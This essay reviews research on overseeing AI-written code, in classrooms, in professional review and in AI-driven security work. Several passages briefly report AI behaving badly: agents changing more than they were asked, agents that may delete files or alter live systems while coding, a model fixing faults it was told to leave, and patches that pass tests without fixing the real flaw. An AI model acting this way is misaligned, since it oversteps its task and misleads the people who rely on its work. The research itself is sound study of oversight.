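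In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) required some participants to explain the model's code before they could use it. The experiment had 78 participants, mostly undergraduates, who knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a popular library for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build an application for choosing courses. One group of 26 worked by hand, and another could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The third had the same model, but a plug-in blocked its code until the participant explained how it worked. GPT-4o graded each explanation from 1 to 5 and generated guiding questions if the grade was below 3.

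The researcher then turned off the AI, put a fault into each application, and gave everyone 30 minutes to find and repair it.

| | By hand | AI with explanations | Unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the application | 65.2% | 89.1% | 92.4% |
| Average time to build it | 88 min | 65 min | 48 min |
| Repaired the fault without AI | 69.2% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

Participants who had to explain the code were more than twice as likely to repair it as those who didn't, and their applications were about as good. By a rough calculation, the true difference in repair rates between the two AI groups could be from 14 to 63 percentage points, and even 14 points would be well worth 16 extra minutes.

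But the plug-in may have prepared people for this fault. It asked them how the code "handles state updates" (changes to the data the application tracks), and the fault was in a state update. The original code used `await` to wait for the database to confirm an enrolment before showing the course on the screen. Without `await`, the course could appear at once and vanish when the user refreshed the page. A fault in the rule for overlapping classes, for example, would have been a fairer test of whether explaining helps people understand a whole program.

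The result also doesn't show that explaining the model's code is as good as writing one's own. The gap between those two groups is small, but with so few people in each, the true difference could favour either. Those who wrote their own code had met only 42% of the requirements when their time ran out, so they may have had less code to search.

Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average to give an explanation that passed, and most rejected answers just repeated the prompt or the names in the code. At first, 72% of the group called the plug-in annoying or an obstacle. Six people with unrestricted AI also repaired the fault. They had asked the model for an explanation about four times each, while those who failed had hardly asked at all. As in the Trio trial, we can't tell whether asking helped or whether people who ask are better at repairing code anyway.

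### Debugging for an AI learner

In most of these exercises, somebody else has chosen the tests. *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes HypoCompass, a system in which the student writes them. Acting as a teaching assistant, she reads a programming problem and writes tests for it before she sees any code. Several AI "students" then bring her faulty programs. For each one, she picks a test that reveals the fault and chooses an explanation from a list. If she is right, the AI student corrects the program and shows her the change. If she is wrong, it says it is confused and points to something the program does that her explanation doesn't fit.

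In HypoCompass, the learner never writes or repairs any code, so she can concentrate on what might be wrong. Klahr and Carver's debugging lessons similarly taught the steps explicitly instead of waiting for children to discover them. Nineteen novices scored 12% higher on a test after using HypoCompass than before, and finished 14% faster. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from having taken a similar test shortly before.

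When Ma and colleagues asked the model to fix only the fault that an explanation described, it almost always fixed every other fault too, so a student with a half-right answer would have seen a program that worked. They reduced these extra fixes by 70% by having the model translate the explanation into one small replacement of old code with new. A similar method might help a model follow a learner's instructions literally, rather than quietly correct a pupil who tells the Turtle to turn 60 degrees at each corner of a triangle.

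### Courses that build the model in

Some teachers have changed whole courses instead of adding an exercise. Oliveira, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning*, had a model review code that master's students submitted in team projects. The model used a checklist of eight kinds of defect, such as poor names, duplicated code and faulty logic, and commented without supplying corrected code. Students changed their submissions after 32% of the successful reviews in 2023 and 33% in 2024.

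Those changes may not have been responses to the reviews, since students often keep working on a submission anyway. When the reviewer finds a fault, the student repairs it but gets no practice at noticing faults, which is the part of an audit that needs practice most. A teacher could perhaps reverse the roles and have students use the checklist to review the model's code.

*From Code-Centric to Concept-Centric* (Al-Khalifa, 2026) describes a natural language processing course in Riyadh where students could have a model write all their code. The code counted for 20% of the lab grade and a log of their prompts for 30%. The other half was for written answers about the ideas, such as why one method had classified texts better than another. The 19 students, who already knew Python, gave an average of 4.4 out of 5 to the statement that the labs taught them the concepts.

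That is a reasonable trade-off if the programs are only a means of studying language, much as a child can learn from *The Phantom Fishtank* without writing it. But the only evidence is students' self-reports, and Al-Khalifa acknowledges that students may have had a model write their reflections too. Some students found it hard to check whether the model's answers were right. Al-Khalifa calls this a "bootstrapping problem", because students need basic knowledge to judge the code but have traditionally gained it by writing code.

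### Whether to write by hand first

Teachers can address the bootstrapping problem by withholding the model until students can program a little, or by using it from the first week and teaching students to read, test and correct its code.

*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest trial of the second approach, a Python course in which more than 500 students at a large American university used GitHub Copilot from the first week. The course spent less time than usual on writing code from scratch and more on testing, debugging and dividing problems into parts. The final exam included seven questions that other universities had used before language models. Students did about as well as the earlier international average on most of them and 11% better on explaining a piece of code.

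This is encouraging, but all seven questions were about tracing or explaining code, so they don't show whether students could write code as well as earlier classes could. The comparison is also with other universities, whose students may have been stronger or weaker. And students had a good reason to learn to work without Copilot, because roughly half the grade came from exam questions they had to answer unaided.

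About a quarter of survey respondents worried that they relied on Copilot too much. A few wanted the course to introduce Copilot later. One of them had turned it off after two or three weeks and knew people "who can't code because of co-pilot". Vadaparty and colleagues wonder whether students should write more of the code themselves at the beginning of the term and gradually hand that work over to Copilot.

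The study of children who learned Python with Codex partly supports both sides. Using the model from the beginning, alongside practice by hand, did not measurably harm their learning, but those who gained most had already learned the ideas in Scratch. This suggests that learners benefit from first building something themselves, though not necessarily in the language the model writes.

Other evidence for writing first is indirect. In the trial by Bergh and Vassar, many of the students with ChatGPT couldn't recall a single line of the program they had just submitted. Students who absorb so little of their first programs have little to compare the next one with. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) cites a study by Lepp and Kaimre of a programming course that allowed AI for homework. Students who reported using it more often did worse on tests and exams taken without it. But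 struggling students may turn to AI more often, so the AI may not have caused their low scores.

None of these studies directly compares programming by hand first with using the model first. An experiment could give two classes the same number of hours of each, in opposite orders, and then test everyone on finding faults. Until someone does that, it seems most sensible to have students write a few small examples of each new idea, such as a loop, before they let a model write loops for them. This takes little time and gives them something to check the model's loops against.

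### Grading what students understand

Teachers can no longer learn much about a student from a working program, so universities are returning to oral exams, which take a lot of staff time. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports that in one introductory course of 628 students, 21 staff spent about 180 hours giving each student two five-minute exams.

Sarne and colleagues had an AI examiner question 247 students about their own code in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Students could use AI to write their programs. Afterwards, each sat in a recorded room for up to 16 minutes and typed answers to three questions about particular lines of their code. The examiner made the next question harder or easier depending on the answer. A second model graded the conversation without direct access to the code, and a third graded the code without seeing the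 conversation. Model fees were at most $1.37 per student on average.

Nearly all the programs passed the automatic tests, so those scores barely differed between students. The exam scores varied. They had no clear relation to the quality of the code (a correlation of −0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but a moderate relation to students' average grades across their degree (0.42). One would expect this if the exam measured understanding and the code did not. However, students with good grades may also be better at typing clear answers under time pressure, and the researchers did not compare the AI's grading with that of human examiners.

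The exam tests comprehension, and some questions come close to an audit. One topic was the command that creates four new processes and how the program handles errors there. A student asked what happens if that command fails may discover that her program ignores the failure, but the examiner has chosen the suspicious line for her.

Unaided repair, as in Sankaranarayanan's experiment, tests more of what a programmer has to do when something breaks. It is also easy to grade by checking whether the program works again. But in that experiment too, participants knew what was going wrong before they started.

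To grade whether students notice faults, a teacher would have to mix correct and faulty programs. She would learn almost nothing from giving each student one program, since a student who guesses is right half the time. With ten programs, half of them faulty, a student who tosses a coin for each still gets eight or more right about one time in 18. The teacher would need to use many short programs, or require students to point to the faulty line or give an input that exposes it, which is much harder to do by luck.

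## How professional oversight of AI-written code differs from the classroom

A teacher who gives students ten programs and plants faults in five knows which five are faulty. When a programmer reviews an agent's change to her company's payment system, nobody knows whether it contains a fault. She has more experience than the student, but her job is also different. Her company wants a working system and has little interest in whether she learns anything from the change, while the teacher usually has a working program already and wants the student to learn.

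| | Classroom | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| The product | A student who has learned something | A working system |
| Who writes the specification | The teacher | Customers, managers and programmers, often incompletely |
| Is the correct answer known? | Usually, and the teacher has tests for it | Often not |
| The code | Short and new | Often long, old and written by many people |
| Faults | Rare in a current model's answers to easy exercises, unless the teacher plants them | More common, and some appear only in unusual cases |
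| Who else checks | Hidden tests, sometimes a teacher | Tests, colleagues and eventually users |
| Who answers for harm | Hardly anyone, since a fault costs the student a few marks | The company, and the programmer to her employer |
| Time for an audit | As much as the teacher thinks the exercise deserves | Whatever other work leaves |

Of the differences in the table, the specification probably changes an audit the most. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents about why they stepped in while an agent was working. About 65% did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Much of their oversight is therefore working out whether the agent is solving the right problem,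 which a student with a well-written exercise rarely has to do.

### One change at a shop, and the same code as homework

Suppose an online shop charges £4 for delivery but delivers free on orders of £50 or more. It wants to take 10% off everything for a week. A programmer asks an agent to add the discount, and gets this:

```
def total(price):
    discounted = price * 0.9
    if discounted >= 50:
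        return discounted
    return discounted + 4
```

Goods worth £52 now cost £46.80, so the customer has to pay for delivery and the total is £50.80. The shop may have intended that, or it may have wanted free delivery for anyone whose goods cost at least £50 before the discount. The request was ambiguous, which affects every order from £50 to about £55.55.

In a careful company, the programmer writes down what the change should do before she asks for it, and she may notice the question about delivery then. If she doesn't, the automated tests probably won't help. An order of £20 should come to £22 and an order of £100 to £90, and the code passes both tests whichever rule the shop had in mind. A test with a £52 order would expose the difference, but whoever writes it has to know the right total.

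A second programmer then reads the change. He might remember that the shop's advertisements promise free delivery on "all baskets over £50", which he could not have learned from the code.

If he misses the problem too, the shop can still limit the damage with a staged release, turning the discount on for a few customers first. With 2,000 orders a day, 4% of them in the affected range, a full release would wrongly charge 80 customers a day for delivery, while a release to 5% of customers would overcharge four. The shop monitors errors, complaints and abandoned baskets during the release. If something looks wrong, it restores the old version and can refund the £4.

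A small first stage also makes the fault harder to notice, because four annoyed customers a day may not complain. Staged release works well against crashes, which show up quickly in any group of customers, but less well against a small charge that looks deliberate.

Now suppose a teacher sets the same function as homework and a student has an agent write it.

| Safeguard | At the shop | In the student's submission |
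|---|---|---|
| Specification | The programmer and her colleagues work it out | The teacher supplies it |
| Automatic tests | The team keeps them and runs them again after every later change | The teacher's tests run when she submits |
| Second reviewer | A colleague who knows the system | Usually nobody before she submits |
| Staged release | A few customers first | None |
| Monitoring | Errors, complaints and sales | None, because nobody uses the program |
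| Rollback | The company restores the old version | None, though she may be able to resubmit |

The student can do without the last three safeguards because nobody will buy anything with her program. But she also gets no customer complaints, so she may never learn of a fault that the tests miss.

A novice who publishes her program is in a worse position than a student or a professional, because she has real users but no teacher to write the specification and no colleague to read the code. Vibe coding makes it easy to publish a program this way. One programmer in the videos that Sarkar and Drosos analysed built a service to help international students apply for jobs, with user accounts and payments. He knew enough to check the database settings and correct them by hand. A novice could ask an agent for the same service without knowing that those settings existed.

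Professionals don't always have these safeguards either. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 38% relied on automatic tests to review an agent's code and 21% relied on another developer. About a third were freelance or independent, many of whom may have had no colleague to ask.

Public records also suggest that projects often accept AI-written code without a second person reviewing it. Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, looked at 268 accepted changes written by agents. It included only projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars from other users. A human reviewer had looked at 45.5% of the changes. In another version of the index, with 230 changes, the figure was 55.7%. The index is still in development, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of about half. The person who requested a change may also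 have read it without being recorded as a reviewer.

### How experienced developers scan, test and take over

The programmers in Sarkar and Drosos's videos rarely read an agent's code line by line. Their editing software showed new lines in green and deleted lines in red, and they often judged a change by the size and shape of the coloured blocks. They then checked a few key details, such as whether the code called the right function. One programmer accepted many changes within two seconds.

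The physics students in Oslo glanced over code in much the same way, but these programmers knew more code to compare it with. One programmer in the videos saw the AI drawing a diagram out of basic web-page elements and felt that it was "reinventing the wheel", because a ready-made library probably existed. Another checked the names in the new code against those in other files. The programmers also used each scan to learn how the program was organised, so that they would notice if a later change didn't fit.

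The professionals tested the running program often and took over when they thought they could do better. When one got a blank page, he found the error in the browser's error log and asked the AI to fix it. Another formed a theory about a fault, checked it in the code and then told the AI exactly what to change. They also made very small edits by hand, because typing one line was quicker than asking for it.

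Scanning can cause problems later even when the programmer sees what the code does. In another video, a developer building a currency application asked for historical exchange rates, and the model wrote code that let the user pick only a single date. He had wanted a range of dates but kept the code because it was good enough. When he later asked for a range in another part of the program, the new code still fetched only one date. He thought the earlier choice had caused this.

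The experts in these videos were performing for an audience, and one of them skipped a test, saying "let's just wing it". Nobody counted the faults they missed, so the videos show how experts review code quickly but not how well their reviews work.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* found more careful habits. Researchers watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each in 2025, and surveyed 99 others. The nine who were working within their own expertise carefully reviewed every change. Three others, who had unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code, but they still watched its decisions and tested the results. Two of these three refused to let it install extra software.

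Experienced developers may partly turn into vibe coders when they work outside their own field. A sample of 13 can't show how common this is, and participants may review more than usual when they know a researcher is watching. But the finding fits the idea that careful review depends on knowing the kind of code involved, as well as on professional discipline.

The developers also limited how much they had to review at once. Two of them had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time. The researchers had recruited them through AI projects on GitHub, so even people who liked these tools enough to follow them did not simply accept the agent's code.

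Developers exercise much of this control before there is any code to audit. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits on the agent in advance, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. A student who receives a finished function practises only the review. But the developers also found agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, which would have let the delivery charge through at the shop.

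### What happens to review when there is more code

Agents now write much of the code at large technology companies. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*).

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise concludes that humans remain involved in AI research even though AI is automating parts of it.

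The 88% is good evidence that agents there did not usually work alone, but we can infer little from it about how carefully anyone read the code. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) explains that DeepMind counted a change as fully autonomous if a person had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. A change would therefore count as autonomous even if a developer gave one instruction and then studied the result for an hour. If the developer instead told the agent three times that the program was still broken, the change would not count as fully autonomous, even if the developer never read the code.

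The survey by Wu and colleagues is more informative about reading. Its respondents answered in August and September 2026, and half used agents daily.

| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 52% |
| Line-by-line review can't keep up with the agent's code | 69% |
| Reviewing large changes, or changes to several files, is difficult | 55% |
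| Problems in plausible-looking code are difficult to spot | 51% |
| They sometimes approve code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long | 50% |
| They worry about being held responsible for code they don't fully understand or no longer feel is theirs | 46% |

People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of careful reviewers may be below 52%. The survey was also open to anyone who used agents, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, many because people finished suspiciously fast. The results describe 203 people who took the questions seriously and may not hold for developers in general.

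Reading falls behind when agents produce more changes but the time for review stays the same. Suppose a programmer has two hours a day to review eight changes, or 15 minutes for each. If agents triple the number of changes, each gets five minutes. She can read faster, read only some changes closely, or let some wait. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes review as the next bottleneck.

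Many developers seem to review some changes more closely than others. Half of those in Wu and colleagues' survey required an extra human review for high-risk changes, which is sensible if they can tell which changes are risky. The discount at the shop changed only a few lines and probably would not have counted as high-risk. When a proposed change contained a lot of AI-written code, 57% of the developers paid more attention to whether it was unnecessarily large or complex. Those who felt more pressure to keep up with others were more likely to approve code they didn't understand, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

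Some teams no longer expect anyone to understand the whole program. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and nobody on the team has a complete picture of it. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Few people could understand all of a large program before agents existed, but a team could usually ask someone who had written the part in question, and there may be no such person when an agent wrote it.

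*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) examines a project in which reading all the code was unrealistic. It argues that code review is still useful but needs other controls alongside it. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey also wanted some of these controls. When asked what would make them give agents more freedom, 66% of those who answered mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on the agent's actions, a clearer view of those actions, or a way to undo them.

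Developers who use agents also have to check the agent's actions, which most classroom exercises leave out. While writing code, an agent may delete files, read passwords or change a live system, and the finished code may show no trace. Agents often ask permission first. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. So the habit of reading code carefully doesn't seem to carry over to permissions. Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, since many actions are familiar and harmless.

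Among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because people who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

### Rare faults and unused skills

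The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article on industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. This may be harder than the operator's previous work. Bainbridge gave two reasons why even an experienced operator may do it badly.

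One problem is staying attentive when faults are rare. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Reviewing an agent's work takes more than watching a dial, but a programmer may still read for a long time without finding anything. If she reviews 20 changes a day and one in 100 has a serious fault, she will find about one a week at best. If the agent improves and the rate falls to one in 1,000, she will find about one every ten weeks.

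No study cited here has measured whether programmers miss more faults as agents make fewer, but research on permissions and divided attention offers indirect evidence. Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it, and monitored automation less closely when they were busy with other tasks. In their survey, developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing something else were more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand. This link was also weak, and causation could run in either direction.

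Software can improve even when reviewing gets worse. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious faults in 10,000 changes and its reviewer catches 80, so 20 reach users. A better agent makes ten in the same number of changes and its bored reviewer catches only three, so seven reach users. The danger is that the company still believes its reviewer catches 80% of faults and relies on her for a change where a single fault could do great harm.

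Nearly all the Auckland students' code was faulty, so they got no practice at staying alert when most code is correct. A company could use the same exercise but plant harmless faults only occasionally in the changes its reviewers read, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. This would keep reviewers alert and show the company how much they miss, as long as somebody reliably removed the planted faults afterwards.

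Bainbridge's other reason was that operators who no longer run the plant by hand get worse at it, but still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

There is little evidence for this in programming, because gathering it would take years of tests on the same people. Shen and Tamkin tested people on a library that was new to them, so their trial can't show whether people forget skills they already had. Many developers still seem to take the problem seriously. About half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. This is close to Bainbridge's advice, although each developer has to find the time for it.

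### Where later reviewers will learn

Bainbridge also saw a longer-term problem. The people who monitored automated plants in her time had once run them by hand, and the plants depended on skills that the next generation of operators could not be expected to have.

Most people who now review agents' code are in the position of her older operators, since they learned to program before agents existed. One respondent to the survey in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* thought it vital to understand coding before using AI. A beginner who delegates from the start may never gain that understanding. If companies also give agents the work that beginners used to do, there could be fewer people who can review code as experienced programmers retire.

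Agents seem best at that sort of work. In the same survey, developers described simple tasks as suitable for agents 33 times and unsuitable once. The counts were 26 to 0 for repetitive tasks, 20 to 0 for documentation, 19 to 2 for writing tests, and 2 to 15 for work that needs knowledge of the business. These answers date from 2025, and better models have probably made more tasks suitable since then. But companies have often started new programmers on small, well-defined tasks, partly because a senior colleague can check them quickly. The beginners learned the business and the existing code along the way.

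*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found in American payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. AI may not explain the whole fall, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The figures also don't measure training, and a company that hires fewer beginners but teaches them well might produce as many good reviewers as before.

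A company has a weak incentive to train beginners. It pays for the training now and benefits years later, if the beginner stays. It can instead hire someone another company has trained, but this stops working if most companies do it. A shortage of reviewers would raise their pay and make training more attractive, but the response would come late because a beginner needs years to learn a large system.

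People who are less worried can reply that writing code was never a very good way to learn to audit it. Klahr and Carver's pupils learned to debug when someone taught them to, and Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced programmers judged a model's assertions more accurately. A beginner who spends two years reviewing agents' changes with a senior colleague would see far more code than one who spends them writing small functions, and might learn more about faults.

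This reply is convincing about finding faults in short pieces of code, which the experiments tested, but less so about everything else a reviewer knows. The colleague who remembered the shop's promise of free delivery could have learned of it by handling customers' complaints, without writing any code. But to judge whether a change will cause trouble in a ten-year-old system, a reviewer may need to have changed that system herself and dealt with what went wrong.

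Companies could keep some bug fixing for beginners, much as schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators. A new programmer might fix one real bug a week by hand, with a senior colleague asking questions, and then compare her fix with an agent's. This would be slower than giving the bug to an agent, so the company would have to count it as training. Managers would also need to protect the senior colleague's time, which is already short.

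Others think the shortage won't matter because agents will soon check code better than people do. They could be right, but companies have to decide how many beginners to hire before they know. Someone who started work in 2025 would normally be reviewing important changes by the early 2030s. If companies still need her to read code then and she hasn't learned how, they can't quickly make up for the years of practice she missed.

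## Whether automatic checks and AI reviewers can replace a human reader

People who think learners won't need to read code expect language models to become as reliable as compilers, the software that turns programs into the machine code a computer runs. Few programmers read that machine code, because compilers are so reliable that checking it by eye would waste time. They expect that a learner will describe what she wants, automatic tests and a second model will check the program, and hardly anyone will look at the code.

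Automatic checks and AI reviewers can make sense as a replacement for a human reader if they are better than the learner at judging code, even if they are imperfect. The learner may not be very good at it. In a study by Zi and colleagues, students who had completed a Python course correctly predicted what a short AI-written function would return in only about a third of their attempts. If a second model does far better in a few seconds, it is hard to justify months of lessons in reading code.

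The comparison with compilers has a weakness, though, because a compiler starts from a program with one exact meaning, while a language model starts from a request in English. That request can have several meanings, or one clear meaning that isn't what the person needs.

### What tests, proofs and AI reviews establish

Suppose a school gives extra mathematics lessons if its pupils' average mark is below 68. The head teacher asks a model for a program that works out the average of each class and then the average of those averages. She gets this:

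```
def school_average(classes):
    averages = [sum(marks) / len(marks) for marks in classes]
    return sum(averages) / len(averages)
```

One class has 10 pupils, who averaged 80, and the other has 30 pupils, who averaged 60. The program returns 70, so the school doesn't give the extra lessons. But the average over all the pupils is (10 × 80 + 30 × 60) / 40 = 65. The code does exactly what the head teacher asked, but her request was wrong because it gives each pupil in the small class three times as much weight as a pupil in the large one.

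Tests written from her request will pass, because 70 is the right answer to the question she asked. If she tries two classes of the same size and works out the pupils' average by hand, the program's output will match that too.

A formal proof covers more than any number of tests. It is a chain of logical steps showing that a property holds for every possible input, and a computer can check each step. For any *k* classes with at least one pupil each, one could prove that, apart from rounding,

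result = (average of class 1 + … + average of class *k*) / *k*

This is true, but the school still makes the wrong decision. An AI reviewer that compares the code with the request should also approve it. A good one might ask whether the head teacher meant to count small and large classes equally, but she would have to answer, because it depends on what she wants the average for.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
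|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gives the expected answers in the chosen cases | All other cases, and whether the expected answers are right |
| Formal proof | The stated property holds for every input the proof covers | Any property nobody stated, and whether the stated one is what the person needs |
| AI review | A model judged that the code meets the request | Whether that judgement is right, and whether the request was |

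A correct proof can also be nearly useless. For example, someone could prove that the school's result always lies between the lowest and highest marks. That is true of this program and of the correct one, but also of a program that always returns the first pupil's mark.

Somebody also has to make sure that the tests run. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, examined the tests from an earlier study of AI reviewers. For one large group of problems, each test file put three checks in a function that nothing called, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 with bugs. When Farrag made the checks run, none of the buggy programs passed.

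### How well models review code

Farrag mainly set out to measure AI reviewers, and had six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, judge short Python and Java programs against written requirements. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted about 1% of the faulty programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones.

If a model this accurate reviewed 1,000 programs, 100 of them faulty, it would accept one faulty program and reject 33 correct ones. Programmers as accurate as Kaufman and colleagues' participants would accept 51 faulty programs and reject 235 correct ones. The comparison is rough because those participants judged single assertions, not whole programs, but the difference is very large.

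The models also found faults that people had missed. At first they seemed to reject 10.6% of the correct programs. Farrag then looked for inputs that made the supposedly correct programs fail, and found defects in 79 reference solutions, which researchers use as examples of correct code and which had passed the tests. In a systematic check of the rejected programs, a model had already identified the defect in 29 of 39 newly confirmed cases. But Farrag searched mainly among programs that a model had rejected, so some faulty programs that all six models accepted may still count as correct. The true share of faults they missed could therefore be higher than 1%.

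*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the study that Farrag repeated, found that earlier models often rejected correct code, especially when also asked to explain and fix it. With that request and the original scoring, the earlier models rejected about 61% of the programs labelled correct, while the newer models Farrag tested rejected about 20%. Of 121 fixes that the newer models proposed for programs with no known defect, 35 failed the tests or didn't run, so a learner who accepts every suggestion will sometimes replace a working program with a broken one.

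Reviewing changes to real software is much harder. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 changes to open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a defect that someone later fixed. The best AI reviewers found about a third of these defects and nearly half of the most serious ones. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), a separate agent revised the code according to each reviewer's comments, and tests then checked whether the revision had dealt with the known issues. Tools including Claude Code and Codex found about 40% of these issues.

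These results don't show that people review better than AI. The project's developers had already missed every defect in Pereira and colleagues' collection, and an AI found a third of them. The strongest model their AI reviewers used, GPT-5.2, is also about a year old, and current models would probably do better.

The results suggest that AI reviewers are much less reliable without a short, complete requirement. To review a change to a large project, a reviewer may need to know what the change's author intended and how the rest of the system works. Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide alone whether to accept a change.

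Someone who can't read code may also find it hard to tell a good AI reviewer from a bad one. About 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful in some way, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A novice who received several sensible comments would have little reason to suspect that the reviewer had missed the most important defect.

### Models that review their own work

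A second review adds most when the two reviewers miss different faults. If each misses one fault in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25, but the second review adds nothing if they miss the same faults.

The same product often writes the code and reviews it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) covers about 249,000 agent-written changes on GitHub that an AI had reviewed. For about 208,000 of them, at least one review came from the product that had written the change. The data included only reviews by AI, so people may have reviewed many of the changes as well.

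A model can find many of its own mistakes when asked to look. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, a program that solves logical problems, to prove that 89 pieces of AI-written code contained security flaws. When the models reviewed their own code for such flaws, they recognised 70 of the 89. A learner who asks for this review is therefore probably safer than one who doesn't, but the models still missed about a fifth of the flaws. All the code was faulty, so the experiment can't show how often models wrongly flag sound code they have written.

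AI review may catch more errors when a different model does the second review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment was small, was run by one researcher, and used models that newer ones have since replaced.

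Neither kind of review would have helped the head teacher much if both models had accepted her request without questioning it. A different model can miss different bugs, but it starts from the same wrong specification.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI's clearest contribution has been finding security flaws in widely used software. On CyberGym, an academic test of this ability, models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

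In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. OpenAI said AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). No beginner could have found these flaws by reading the code, and experts had not dealt with them either. This supports the view that people should leave such searches to AI.

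*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside security audit found one of the two PHP flaws in 2024. PHP's security team knew about it but could not agree on a repair, because some fixes might have broken existing software and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to run an attacker's code. The AI companies' review got both flaws serious attention, but the developers still had to decide which side effects of a repair they could accept, and that depends on what PHP's users need.

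Many other flaws found by AI are waiting for people to deal with them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives researchers and companies access to its models to look for flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security company VulnCheck's analysis of the project's public ledger. In early November, the ledger listed 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. It marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. The ledger had gained only 15 fixes in the previous two months, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

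The ledger probably makes repair look slower than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. But Anthropic wrote in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 possible flaws, and that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check them.

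This checking requires skill. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November, he had assessed 34 with the help of Anthropic's scanner and other tools, concluding that 19 were not security flaws and confirming six as minor. A person who couldn't read the code would have had to accept all of these reports, reject them all or ask another model.

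AI can also write repairs, but a repair may pass the tests without solving the problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious and complicated flaws to fix. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's other behaviour. They often fixed only some of the places where an attacker could get in, or added code that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause.

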